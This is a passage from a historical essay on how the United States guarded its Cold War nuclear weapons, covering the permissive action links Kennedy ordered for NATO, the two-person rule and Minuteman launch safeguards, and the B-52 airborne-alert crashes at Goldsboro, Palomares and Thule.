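- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
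- preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already dealt with part of the danger from a deranged individual, and that the locks would give "further and probably decisive protection against individual psychotics." He thought they would also deter troops from using weapons on their own authority. He did not believe that the locks then available could fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized, and he left the legal question to others.

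He did not recommend a particular aim, but he gave the president five options. The costs here are rounded.

| Option | Weapons to be locked | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $3 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8 million |
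| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15 million |
| 5 | Option 4, plus the American systems in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23 million |

On June 6 Kennedy chose the fifth and largest option, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to pay for it. More than half of the money was for locks on weapons that were assigned to American forces and that no ally was supposed to fire. Those locks would have been unnecessary if Kennedy had been concerned only about allied pilots and colonels.

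He probably went further partly because he did not entirely trust American commanders either, as his policy of April 1961 suggests, and partly because it would have been awkward to tell the allies that only their weapons needed locks. Holifield complained that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon insisted on treating the allies and American forces alike. When they decided not to give two-stage hydrogen bombs to allied alert aircraft, for instance, they also removed them from American alert aircraft.

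Wiesner's plan used different equipment for different weapons. Warheads for longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get the electromechanical lock. Bombs that could not easily take it would have an ordinary mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug until something better was ready. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The plan included no solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might take close to the front line.

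The control a lock provides also depends on who holds its code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If a distant headquarters held the code, a unit could not arm its weapons until headquarters passed it on. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the unit would be as ready to fire as it was without a lock. Wiesner offered this to reassure people who worried about readiness, but it also meant that officials could give up most of the locks' benefit in a crisis without removing any of them.

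### The military's objections

In September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to leave the chairmanship of the Joint Chiefs to become NATO's supreme commander, discussed the locks with Holifield's committee. He accepted that they were useful in some places, but he worried about putting them on weapons that only Americans could reach, and about doing it in a hurry. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said, by a device that kept commanders from using their weapons. Communications would be precarious in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons they could not fire.

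This was a serious objection, and the committee's own discovery of the telephone lines supported it. But Wiesner had argued that a simple system of codes should work wherever an order to fire could get through. If neither an order nor a code could reach the troops, a lock would matter only if they were going to fire anyway, either on their own initiative or because someone had given them authority in advance. Lemnitzer did not say that he wanted this, but his example shows that a lock would take away local commanders' ability to fire without a further order, which is what Kennedy's policy was intended to limit. The objection still has some force, because a lock could also stop a crew from carrying out a real order if the code did not arrive with it.

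The committee had done the most to promote PALs, but by then it had become more cautious and shared some of the military's doubts about the broad programme. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further" than the committee's members expected. They wanted some experience with the locks before the government put them on everything, and they saw no need for them on American ships, where the weapons were "completely in our own hands".

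The first locks went to American units in charge of missiles in Europe about seven months after the money became available, which Stevens considers remarkably fast. The batteries and chargers were unreliable, and the engineers Sandia sent to Europe faced what Stevens describes as extreme resentment among the military. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the NATO programme among the government's most urgent projects.

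### Where the locks did not go

Better locks spread much more slowly. Wiesner had recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons, so that the option of using the lock would always exist, and developing improved equipment to replace the stopgaps. Sandia began working on both, and on more advanced systems to protect weapons that had fallen into the wrong hands. According to Stevens, it had completed the advanced projects by 1965 and then shelved the technology to wait for a customer. Some weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks in the early 1980s.

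The Navy resisted the locks longest. Kennedy's 1962 programme included the bombs for aircraft carriers in European waters but not submarine missiles, which went without a lock requiring a code from outside the vessel for the rest of the Cold War. The reasons were much the same as those Lemnitzer and Holifield gave. A submarine on patrol had an all-American crew, and no foreign army or mob could get at its missiles. It was also hard to reach by radio, and it had to be able to strike back even if a Soviet attack had destroyed the headquarters that would send the code.

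However, the same isolation would make it harder for anyone to stop a crew that decided to fire without orders. If PALs had been meant mainly to stop Americans from acting without authority, the submarines should have been among the first to get them. Their exemption suggests that the fear of losing weapons to foreigners mattered more, or at least that it was much easier to act on when the navy did not have to give up any readiness.

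### How much rivalry had to do with it

The best documented motives are the fear of seizure and doubts about legal custody, which both run through the committee's hearings and report. They were closely related, because weapons that the United States did not really control were both easier to seize and harder to justify legally. Holifield, who was worried about seizure, reminded Lemnitzer that gunmen had recently put seven bullets into the French president's car, and said nobody knew who might come to power in France if Charles de Gaulle died. Officials also wrote often about the danger of a deranged officer, but Wiesner thought it was already partly under control. Accidents had little to do with the decision. None of Wiesner's four aims concerned them, although the switch itself came from accident research.

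None of these motives required a new Soviet threat. The people who pushed for the locks were members of Congress defending a law, scientists with a device to offer, and a new president who distrusted the arrangements he had inherited. The people who spoke most about fighting the Soviet Union wanted fewer locks or wanted them later. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy himself relaxed a restriction on loading weapons onto NATO's alert aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that tension with the Soviet Union directly produced stricter control.

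Still, rivalry was the main reason the weapons were in Europe and some had to be ready within 15 minutes. That readiness made the older method of control, physical separation, unworkable. American custodians could hold on to the arming plug of an Honest John because its crew could expect some warning. Where commanders thought they could not accept the delay, they gave up separation, and engineers later added a lock that restored part of the lost control. Much the same had happened earlier with the sealed pit.

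Rivalry also helps to explain why the remedy came quickly once Kennedy wanted it. The United States had laboratories full of weapons engineers, a half-developed switch and a Congress used to paying for urgent nuclear projects. The locks made each weapon safer from misuse, but they also made it easier to send more weapons that somebody might misuse. Kennedy had stopped deliveries to allied forces in 1961 and resumed them once a lock programme was under way. From 1961 to the end of 1963, the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe rose by 60 percent, according to the Pentagon history. This was partly because the United States wanted to keep promises to its allies, but Kennedy would have found the increase harder to justify without the locks.

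With less rivalry, the United States would probably have had fewer weapons in Europe and kept more of them in storage, with a vital part, the arming plug, in American hands. The PAL would then have come later, if at all, because holding the plug would have given the United States much of the same control. Even with the rivalry unchanged, NATO could have kept fewer armed aircraft waiting on its runways if the allies had paid sooner for an army that could stop a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. The NATO policy that Kennedy approved in April 1961 aimed at such an army, and Holifield and Lemnitzer both wanted the allies to raise larger conventional forces.

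## The two-person rule, personnel screening and control of Minuteman launches

The two-person rule was the main protection against unauthorized use of U.S.-based bombers and long-range missiles, which the locks Kennedy ordered in 1962 did not cover. Under the rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or be able to launch one alone.

### What a second person can prevent

At a storage site, two qualified people go in together and stay where each can watch the other, which Blair (2015) describes as "looking over each others shoulders". Both have to know the work well enough to notice a wrong move. The same rule applied to people working on a loaded bomber on the ground. In flight, a pilot who wanted to drop a bomb without orders would have needed other crew members to help him, or at least not to stop him.

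To launch Minuteman, the main American land-based missile from the 1960s on, two officers in an underground launch centre had to turn keys. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) says that a launch also needed two officers in a second centre, and that any other centre in the squadron could send a signal to stop it. The Navy, which had no coded locks on its submarine missiles, claimed that at least 30 crew members had to cooperate to fire one, but others thought the number was lower.

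The rule works well against one person who is deranged, careless or disloyal, but less well if the two people influence each other. Suppose one officer in a thousand would at some point turn a key without a proper order. If the two officers acted independently, the chance that both would do so would be one in a million. But if an officer who had decided to launch could persuade his partner one time in ten, the chance would be one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

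Scientists who reviewed Minuteman argued in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) that it was wrong to treat the actions of people in similar surroundings as independent, because hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Nobody knew how likely groups were to collude. Dumas (2001), writing about human error in nuclear forces, likewise argued that giving responsibility to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence. Boredom, isolation and stress can wear down both officers in a launch centre at once.

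A second person also doesn't protect against a false order that looks genuine, because two conscientious officers will check the codes, find them correct and launch. The rule did not apply to the president, the only person who could authorize a Minuteman launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause, and to keep a president from being rushed into retaliating.

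### The RAND study of 1958

Fred Iklé of RAND, a research organization that then worked mainly for the Air Force, studied these dangers with Gerald Aronson and Albert Madansky. In October 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors, the kind of device that Sandia nicknamed the "goofproofer".

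Iklé later explained his reasoning in a recollection reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *Nuclear Explosion*. He argued that the threat of retaliation can discourage a deliberate attack but can't prevent an accident or dissuade a madman. He recalled that until 1957 weapons had no safety locks, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. The date is doubtful, since he was still proposing locks in October 1958 and the first PALs came several years later.

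The government adopted both ideas, but it is hard to say how much the study influenced the decision. According to Stevens, the sensors arrived at Sandia in 1958 and were added to existing weapons from 1959 to 1961, so engineers were probably working on them before they could have read Iklé. The coded lock grew out of Sandia's own work and Agnew's visit to Europe. The Air Force had also set up a group to study the safety of its nuclear weapons in 1957 and 1958. Iklé may have strengthened the case for measures that others were already developing.

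### Removing people from nuclear duty

The two-person rule depends on most of the people on duty being fit for it. The armed services ran the Personnel Reliability Program to keep out those who were not. Abrams estimated that in the mid-1980s it covered about 120,000 people, including pilots, missile crews, guards and storage workers. Candidates went through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their files and an interview. Their commanders were then supposed to watch for signs of trouble and remove anyone who became unreliable.

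Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, collected the Pentagon's figures. His follow-up, Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, includes these:

| Year | People in the programme | Removed that year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

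The yearly figures for 1975 to 1990 add up to 66,133 removals by the services, 370 fewer than the total Abrams prints. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals and physical, mental or character traits for another 20 percent. Most of the rest were for court-martials and other trouble with the law, poor attitude, alcohol or negligence. Abrams thought the removal rate fell in the 1980s mainly because the military began testing for drugs and adopted a policy of "zero tolerance" in 1981.

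A high removal rate could mean that many unfit people got in, or that commanders were good at finding them. When Abrams publicized the earlier figures in 1985, a Defense Department spokesman said the military was satisfied with the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Abrams's data don't support his 1991 claim that, on average, at least 1,900 unstable people were still in the nuclear forces at any one time. The 1,900 were removed over a year, and the number on duty at once depends on how long each went undetected. Some were removed for smoking marijuana or lacking motivation, which doesn't make someone unstable. But the figure leaves out anyone who wasn't caught.

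Events at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State suggest that the programme missed some alarming cases. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine guard who had passed the screening shot himself in a watchtower. He had talked of suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. A year later a missile technician, who had also passed, killed two of his crewmates and a shop clerk before killing himself, according to the official account. Navy investigators found that he had been known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had heard none of this.

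Screening also conflicted with the need to fill posts. At one Army missile site, a company commander ignored a request for drug detection for three months because he did not expect to get replacements. Doctors could only advise on whether to remove someone. The commander made the final decision and would have to run the unit without that person. The Pentagon described the programme as a peacetime measure that might be impractical to follow in war, so screening could lapse when crews were under the greatest strain.

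### Fifty missiles at a time

When the Air Force began deploying long-range missiles in the late 1950s, it wanted a force it could launch within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019). Earlier, liquid-fueled missiles could take up to 15 minutes to launch. The solid-fueled Minuteman could launch in seconds and could not be recalled, according to another National Security Archive account.

In the 1961 Minuteman design, five launch centres controlled a squadron of 50 missiles in unattended silos through a network of buried cables. Crews had to launch within two minutes of receiving the signal. A squadron's missiles launched together, some after a short delay, so commanders could hold back a whole squadron but not individual missiles. They also could not interrupt the sequence if the first missile had been launched by mistake.

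John Rubel, a senior civilian in the Pentagon's research office, sent the Air Force a memorandum about Minuteman in November 1960. By December, Air Force officers were discussing the missile's "operational characteristics of concern to DOD". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman's flexibility in April 1961 and about both its flexibility and its safety in July. Later that month the secretary of the Air Force appointed a nine-member committee led by James Fletcher, an aerospace executive, with only one member from the military.

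Air Force engineers aimed to make the calculated chance of an accidental launch extremely small. The committee thought such numbers meant very little, because there was probably a much higher chance that nobody had thought of the worst type of failure. About a thousand wires ran from each launch centre, and the squadron worked somewhat like one big computer that nobody had experience operating.

It found that during maintenance, one person could reach the equipment in a silo and learn the launch codes. Given enough time, that person could then have imitated the orders from two launch centres and fired the whole squadron. It also found that if one centre sent a launch order and another cancelled it, the missiles stayed primed, and a single further order could launch them. By then the officers would be "quite trigger happy", and some might not know that the missiles were primed.

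The committee's engineers also worried that the decoder in each silo started again immediately after a wrong code. With about a quarter of a million possible codes and several tries a second, they estimated that a random electrical signal would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours. They did not think such a signal was especially unlikely, since power supplies can fail, and they suggested that Western Electric, an outside company studying how the system might fail, could test the idea. The committee suggested a wait of at least a minute after each wrong code. Trying every code would then have taken about six months.

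The committee considered two people too few to control a weapon that could launch 50 missiles at once. It also proposed a barrier to keep the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch. The two-person rule has workers in a storage bunker watch each other for mistakes as they handle a bomb, but launch officers need to make up their own minds about an order.

### The launch-enable switch

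The committee mainly recommended a switch, separate from the launch network, that would keep every missile disabled until officers received an order to enable it. Ideally, a person beside each silo would have operated the switch by hand. The Air Force's missile office replied that manning 600 silos around the clock would double the operating cost over five years, and that the operators would need shelters as strong as the silos. The committee settled for switches in the launch centres, each controlling ten missiles through separate wires from those that carried launch orders.

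Contractors estimated that this system would cost tens of millions of dollars. The most flexible alternative would have cost more than $100 million and made Minuteman only slightly safer. The committee could not check the estimates. Launching missiles would take longer with the system it chose than with the others, because officers would first have to open a safe, and the system would lose much of its flexibility if an attack destroyed some of the launch centres. The committee accepted those drawbacks to make the missiles safer in peacetime.

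Time was a bigger obstacle than money. A major change could take two years to get from proposal to operational squadron, and the Air Force wanted its first missile ready in July 1962, ten months after the committee reported. The committee warned that the period before a squadron had all 50 missiles would be "extremely dangerous", because several of the safeguards would not yet work. The Air Force still readied its first few Minutemen during the Cuban missile crisis that October.

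In December 1961 the Strategic Air Command wrote to the head of missile development about how the committee's changes would affect it. The Air Force evidently adopted some version of the enable switch, since later crew manuals included a separate enabling step. Other dangers remained. A 1962 manual quoted by Blair warned crews that a particular alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met, and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown.

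### Eight zeros

An enable switch protects against stray signals and hasty officers, but does little to stop a group of officers who agree to launch without orders, unless someone outside the launch centre holds a code. In August 1963, officials put off deciding whether to give Minuteman a coded lock like those in Europe until they had studied its feasibility, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

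According to the National Park Service, Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was directly responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for another 40. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described asking McNamara what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on these missiles. Blair claimed that until 1977 the panel that unlocked the missiles had eight dials, that crews had to leave them all at zero, and that every crew knew this. The Air Force told Congress in a written rebuttal that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

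Blair's evidence comes mostly from the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual told crews to keep the dials at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else, so crews only turned a switch. A revised manual of March 1978 told them to insert an unlock code first. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command was removing the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability", after which the code would arrive with the order to launch.

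Before the change, then, the crews had everything they physically needed to launch. The Air Force left this out of its denial, and Blair is right that it is the most important fact. It is less certain that the zeros were the code. The 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned the switch, so the equipment may have stored the real code while the dials sat in a neutral position. In that case, the denial could be literally true but still misleading.

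Blair's service and the 1973 manual are good evidence for the early 1970s. For the 1960s, his case depends more on his statement that no earlier manual in the series, going back to 1962, mentions unlock codes. Even with the dials at zero, one rogue officer could not have launched missiles alone, because a launch still needed four officers in two centres.

The change in 1977 came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. The remaining officers would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift, and it needed the outside code to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

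### Rivalry and civilian distrust

Competition with the Soviet Union explains why the Air Force wanted missiles that two officers could launch within minutes, and much of its hurry to get them. To field Minuteman sooner, the Air Force tested the missile, built the silos and trained the crews at the same time, which left little room to correct the design. Fletcher's committee concluded that its safety measures could have been included two or three years earlier, when the Air Force first reviewed the design. The Strategic Air Command had a say at that stage, but the Pentagon's civilian officials and the president's science advisers did not.

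Those civilians later forced a decision, but at first they complained more about flexibility than about safety. They wanted a president to be able to fire a few missiles without firing hundreds, partly to keep a limited war from growing into an all-out one. The enable switch also served this purpose, because it let commanders hold back missiles in groups of ten. A device that only improved safety might have been harder to get installed in the first squadrons.

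The military's role was mixed. The Strategic Air Command already required two people for almost every operation with nuclear weapons. The Air Force's missile office had brought in Western Electric before the committee reported. The committee found the office mostly cooperative, but reluctant to recommend changes that threatened the schedule.

Other countries' practices also suggest that the Soviet threat was not enough to produce these safeguards. Britain faced the same threat, but Abrams found that it had no special screening for people who handled nuclear weapons. China kept its warheads off its missiles, so a crew would have needed about two hours to launch one. Its government apparently saw little danger of a deranged individual doing so. With less rivalry, the United States might have accepted a similar delay, which would have made the enable switch and the outside code much less important.

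## Bombers on airborne alert and the accidents that ended it

For much of the 1960s, the Strategic Air Command kept about a dozen bombers in the air day and night with hydrogen bombs aboard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) counts five crashes of nuclear-armed B-52s, the command's main long-range bomber, between January 1961 and January 1968. None caused a nuclear explosion, but one came close, and two others scattered plutonium over Spain and Greenland.

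### Why the command wanted bombers in the air

For its first ten years, the Strategic Air Command flew from bases that Soviet forces could hardly reach. In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union acquired hydrogen bombs, built up its long-range bombers and developed ballistic missiles. American planners expected an enemy with weaker forces to rely on surprise, according to the command's official history of its alert force (1991). The command's bombers, parked on a limited number of airfields, would be the first target.

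The command responded by keeping a third of its bombers and tankers loaded and fuelled on the ground, with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. General Thomas Power, who had taken over that summer, started this ground alert on October 1, 1957, three days before the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik. The launch made the problem more pressing, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might soon carry a warhead to the United States. In November, Power told his crews to expect a few hours' warning at most, and "a mere fraction of an hour" once missiles were ready.

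The military case for airborne alert was that a bomber already in the air did not need warning of an attack to survive it. A bomber on a runway would survive only if a warning came, somebody believed it and the crew took off in time. Power also wanted to impress the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had to know about the flights to be deterred by them. Officials in Washington were more reticent and did not let Power announce the flights until January 18, 1961. Even then, he had to call them "airborne indoctrination training".

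### How the flights worked

In a spring 1959 test, one unit kept five B-52s in the air for four months, refuelled by ten tankers. By 1961 the command had flown more than 6,000 alert sorties. The best-known form of the programme, Operation Chrome Dome, lasted until 1968. Bombers on the southern route crossed the Atlantic and refuelled over the Mediterranean, while those on the northern route flew a large loop around Canada and refuelled near Alaska late in the flight. Each mission took about 24 hours, so keeping 12 bombers aloft required about 12 sorties a day. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Hard Day's Night*, a navigator describes setting out on a 27-hour working day in January 1966.

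The flights used a lot of fuel, maintenance and tanker time, and according to the command's history, their operating costs eventually became unacceptable. At least 14 airmen died in the five crashes. In return, the flights added a small number of very secure bombers to a much larger force. At the end of 1965, the command had 314 bombers on alert and only 12 in the air.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

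Six days after Power's announcement, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons. Three of the eight crew members died.

To drop such a bomb deliberately, the crew would pull a cord in the cockpit that removed safety pins from a small generator inside the bomb. They also had to send a 28-volt signal from the aircraft to move an arm/safe switch inside the bomb. As the bomb fell away, a cable would pull free and the generator would supply power. Switches that sensed air pressure would close on the way down, a parachute would open, and a timer would start the high-voltage battery. When the bomb hit the ground, the impact would crush a switch that sent the firing signal.

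At Goldsboro, the bomb bay twisted so violently that it pulled the pins from the first bomb, although nobody had pulled the cord. The pins had to move horizontally to come out, a design meant to prevent an accident. The remaining steps followed "as a natural consequence" of the bomb falling with its generator armed, according to a 1987 Sandia review quoted at length in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). The pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, the timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb landed, it sent the firing signal. Only the arm/safe switch, still set to "safe", prevented a full-scale nuclear explosion.

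The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the drum of the bomb's arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) originally said this bomb had come closer to detonating than the first, because of the "armed" setting, and corrected the mistake two days later. The 1987 review says that this bomb's high explosive went off on impact, but the official account that Stevens repeats says there was no explosion. One piece of the bomb, which contained uranium, was still missing after crews dug down 50 feet in waterlogged farmland. The Air Force then bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

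In 1969 Parker Jones, who was in charge of nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memorandum subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb". He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He counted three failures among the bomb's four safety devices, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). He concluded that this version of the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", as The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports.

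The devices mostly did what their designers intended, so it is harsh to say they failed. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, one engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed. That does not make the design any safer, because the crash resembled a deliberate drop, as Plummer and Greenwood noted accidents often do. Once the pins were out, the arm/safe switch was the only device that did not depend on the fall.

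Other evidence suggests this switch was not a very strong barrier. The Sandia film mentions some 30 incidents in which the same type of switch had operated unintentionally. At Goldsboro, the impact moved the second bomb's switch. McNamara said in January 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion, apparently meaning that a stray current could have armed the bomb. He had a reason to emphasize the danger, because he was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from the president. But Sandia's engineers described the danger in much the same way.

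This evidence is not enough to calculate the probability that the switch would have failed. The 30 incidents would have to be compared with the number of times such switches stayed put, and the forces in a disintegrating aircraft are unlike those in normal handling. But only one working safeguard remained, and it was of a type with a known fault. If it had failed, the bomb would have exploded on the ground and produced heavy fallout, which Wellerstein estimates would have reached fatal levels across nearly a thousand square miles.

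Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved how the Mark 39 behaved in such a crash. Kits were in the supply system, but the Air Force had not installed them. Even Power had complained about the cords in 1959, mainly because he wanted an arrangement that suited his operations better. After the crash, the Air Force withdrew all bombs of this type and stored them until it had modified them. Stevens adds that, as far as he knew, nobody was responsible for checking that safety changes reached the weapons on time. The delay may therefore have been due more to neglect than to opposition, although the command chose to keep flying the old bombs in the meantime.

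The Air Force also strengthened the B-52's structure but did not stop the flights. In March 1961 another armed bomber crashed in California after it lost cabin pressure, descended and ran short of fuel. A third lost its tail in a blizzard over Maryland in January 1964.

### Palomares, January 1966

On January 16, 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs took off from North Carolina on the southern route. It refuelled twice and circled near Turkey. The next day, during its third refuelling, it approached the tanker slightly too fast. The tanker's refuelling boom struck the bomber's frame, the left wing snapped off, and both aircraft crashed, killing seven of the eleven men aboard.

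Three bombs fell around the Spanish village of Palomares, one of them in a tomato field and another near a cemetery. Thorn and Westervelt mention a high-explosive detonation in one bomb, the Strategic Air Command history in two, and the National Security Archive in three. The command's figure is probably the most reliable, because the Air Force recovered the bombs. The government had earlier refitted these weapons to make them one-point safe, and none produced a nuclear yield, but the explosions scattered plutonium over the countryside.

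More than 1,600 Air Force personnel took part in the clean-up, which sent about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. The fourth bomb had fallen into the Mediterranean, where more than 30 Navy ships and a small research submarine searched for it. During the search, Air Force press officers, who were not supposed to confirm that nuclear weapons were involved, told reporters that they had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb". The searchers raised the bomb in April, after 11 weeks, with its arming switch still set to "safe".

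The government had reason to expect the contamination. In early 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash with sealed-pit weapons could scatter plutonium well beyond the reach of the explosion, and that officials might have to evacuate people and clean up. The command began regular airborne alert that year.

The plutonium's effect on people's health is less certain. The Air Force followed a group of men known as the "High 26", who might have had the most serious exposure. In 2001 it reviewed the old sampling records and concluded that exposure had been minimal. But the Air Force was responsible for the accident, and its conclusion can be no more reliable than the samples taken at the time. The PACT Act of 2022 made it easier for American veterans of the Palomares and Thule clean-ups to get benefits for certain cancers, because they no longer had to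 prove that radiation was the cause. The change is not evidence that the plutonium made anyone ill. Some of the plutonium stayed in the ground at Palomares, which has been a grievance for the people there. In 2015 Spain and the United States signed a statement of intent to work out a further clean-up.

### Thule, January 1968

Thule, an American air base in Greenland, had one of the large radars that watched for Soviet missiles. The command worried that if the radar station went silent, nobody would know whether a cable had broken or a Soviet warhead had destroyed the station. It therefore kept a B-52 overhead around the clock so that the crew could tell headquarters what had happened.

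On January 21, 1968, the crew of this bomber brought extra seat cushions aboard and put them too close to a source of heat. Hours into the flight, the cushions caught fire. The crew used up all the fire extinguishers, turned toward Thule for an emergency landing, and bailed out when smoke filled the cabin. Six of the seven men survived. The empty bomber crashed on the sea ice near the base, and all four hydrogen bombs broke apart.

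The bombs had contained more than 13 pounds of plutonium. About half of it ended up along a blackened strip of ice, and most of the rest stuck to the wreckage. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, so the crash was also a diplomatic embarrassment. About 700 people from 70 agencies worked on the clean-up, at first in darkness and at an average of minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit. Over several months they collected 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water, and the last containers left by ship in September.

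American and Danish officials concluded that the remaining radioactivity was no danger to people or wildlife, and surveys of animals in the area found no significant effect. An underwater search never found a uranium rod from one of the bombs, as the National Security Archive notes, so the Strategic Air Command history cannot be right in claiming that the recovery team removed all possible traces of radioactive material. A Danish study persuaded the Archive that the rod was the missing part and that stories of a whole lost bomb are wrong.

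Scott Sagan pointed out a more serious danger than the plutonium. The bomber was there to help headquarters recognize an attack on the radar, but if it crashed into the station, headquarters would lose contact with the radar and the bomber at once, just as it would expect to if a Soviet missile had hit Thule. A nuclear explosion in the crash would look even more like the start of a war. Sandia had warned in 1959 that "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

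The bomber crashed close to the base after trying to land there, with nobody aboard to steer it away from the radar. Several more things would still have had to go wrong to cause a false alarm. The crew had time to report the fire, and losing contact with a single station would probably not have persuaded a president to launch. But the arrangement, which was meant to remove one source of false warnings, added another. Much of this risk was also unnecessary, because an aircraft without bombs could have watched the radar equally well, and the command already kept an unarmed flying headquarters in the air at all times.

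### How the alert ended

The command's history gives the number of B-52s in the air, and of long-range missiles on alert, at the end of each year.

| Year | B-52s in the air | Missiles on alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 10 | 26 |
| 1962 | 12 | 143 |
| 1963 | 11 | 426 |
| 1964 | 9 | 864 |
| 1965 | 12 | 829 |
| 1966 | 3 | 887 |
| 1967 | 4 | 955 |
| 1968 | 0 | 978 |

In 1966 McNamara tried to cancel the flights. The Joint Chiefs resisted, and the two sides compromised on a much smaller programme of about four bombers a day. The day after the Thule crash, the command stopped flying armed bombers on alert.

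The Strategic Air Command history says that the accidents at Palomares and Thule contributed to the decision but "alone were insufficient". It also cites the cost of the flights and the new missiles, which were well protected, quick to launch and much cheaper to operate than bombers. The command also needed its B-52s and crews for the Vietnam War. This explanation is plausible, but the command had reasons to play down the accidents. Its history says that alert operations went on "without incident" until Palomares, which leaves out Goldsboro.

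Missiles made the flights less necessary, but the figures in the table suggest that this did not lead the command to give them up. From 1961 to 1964, the number of missiles on alert grew more than thirtyfold, while the number of bombers in the air barely changed. The big reduction in flights came in 1966, when the missile force hardly grew.

It is less clear how much of that reduction was due to Palomares. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the command had already cut the flights to four bombers by the time of the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 bombers in the air on December 31, 1965, 17 days earlier, unless the cut came at the very start of January. McNamara's case for cancellation did not depend on the crash, since the flights had become expensive and the missiles were in place.

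Thule is a simpler case. The accident determined when the remaining flights stopped, since neither the budget nor the missile force changed on January 21. If it had happened in 1961, the command would probably have kept flying them, as it did after Goldsboro. But by 1968 only four bombers were still on airborne alert, and few people outside the Air Force still thought they were essential.

The Goldsboro accident came closest to a nuclear explosion but had the least effect on the flights. It happened in the United States, and the government could keep the details secret for decades. At Palomares and Thule, the risk of a nuclear explosion was probably lower, but foreign governments and reporters could see the damage. Sandia had also predicted in its 1959 survey that an accident could provoke a public and diplomatic reaction that would force the military to reduce its readiness.

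### Whether the flights were worth the risk

In 1959 or 1960 the argument for airborne alert was fairly good. The United States had almost no long-range missiles ready and, for most of that time, no Polaris submarines on patrol. A surprise missile attack might have destroyed many bombers on their runways, but a dozen B-52s in the air could still have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, and Soviet planners had no way to prevent it.

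The leaders who approved the flights were also too optimistic about the risk. The Joint Chiefs called the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls it "approaches zero". Sandia's engineers were more candid in their survey six months later, writing that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons ready for use. But they too thought that a bomb was extremely unlikely to go off by itself.

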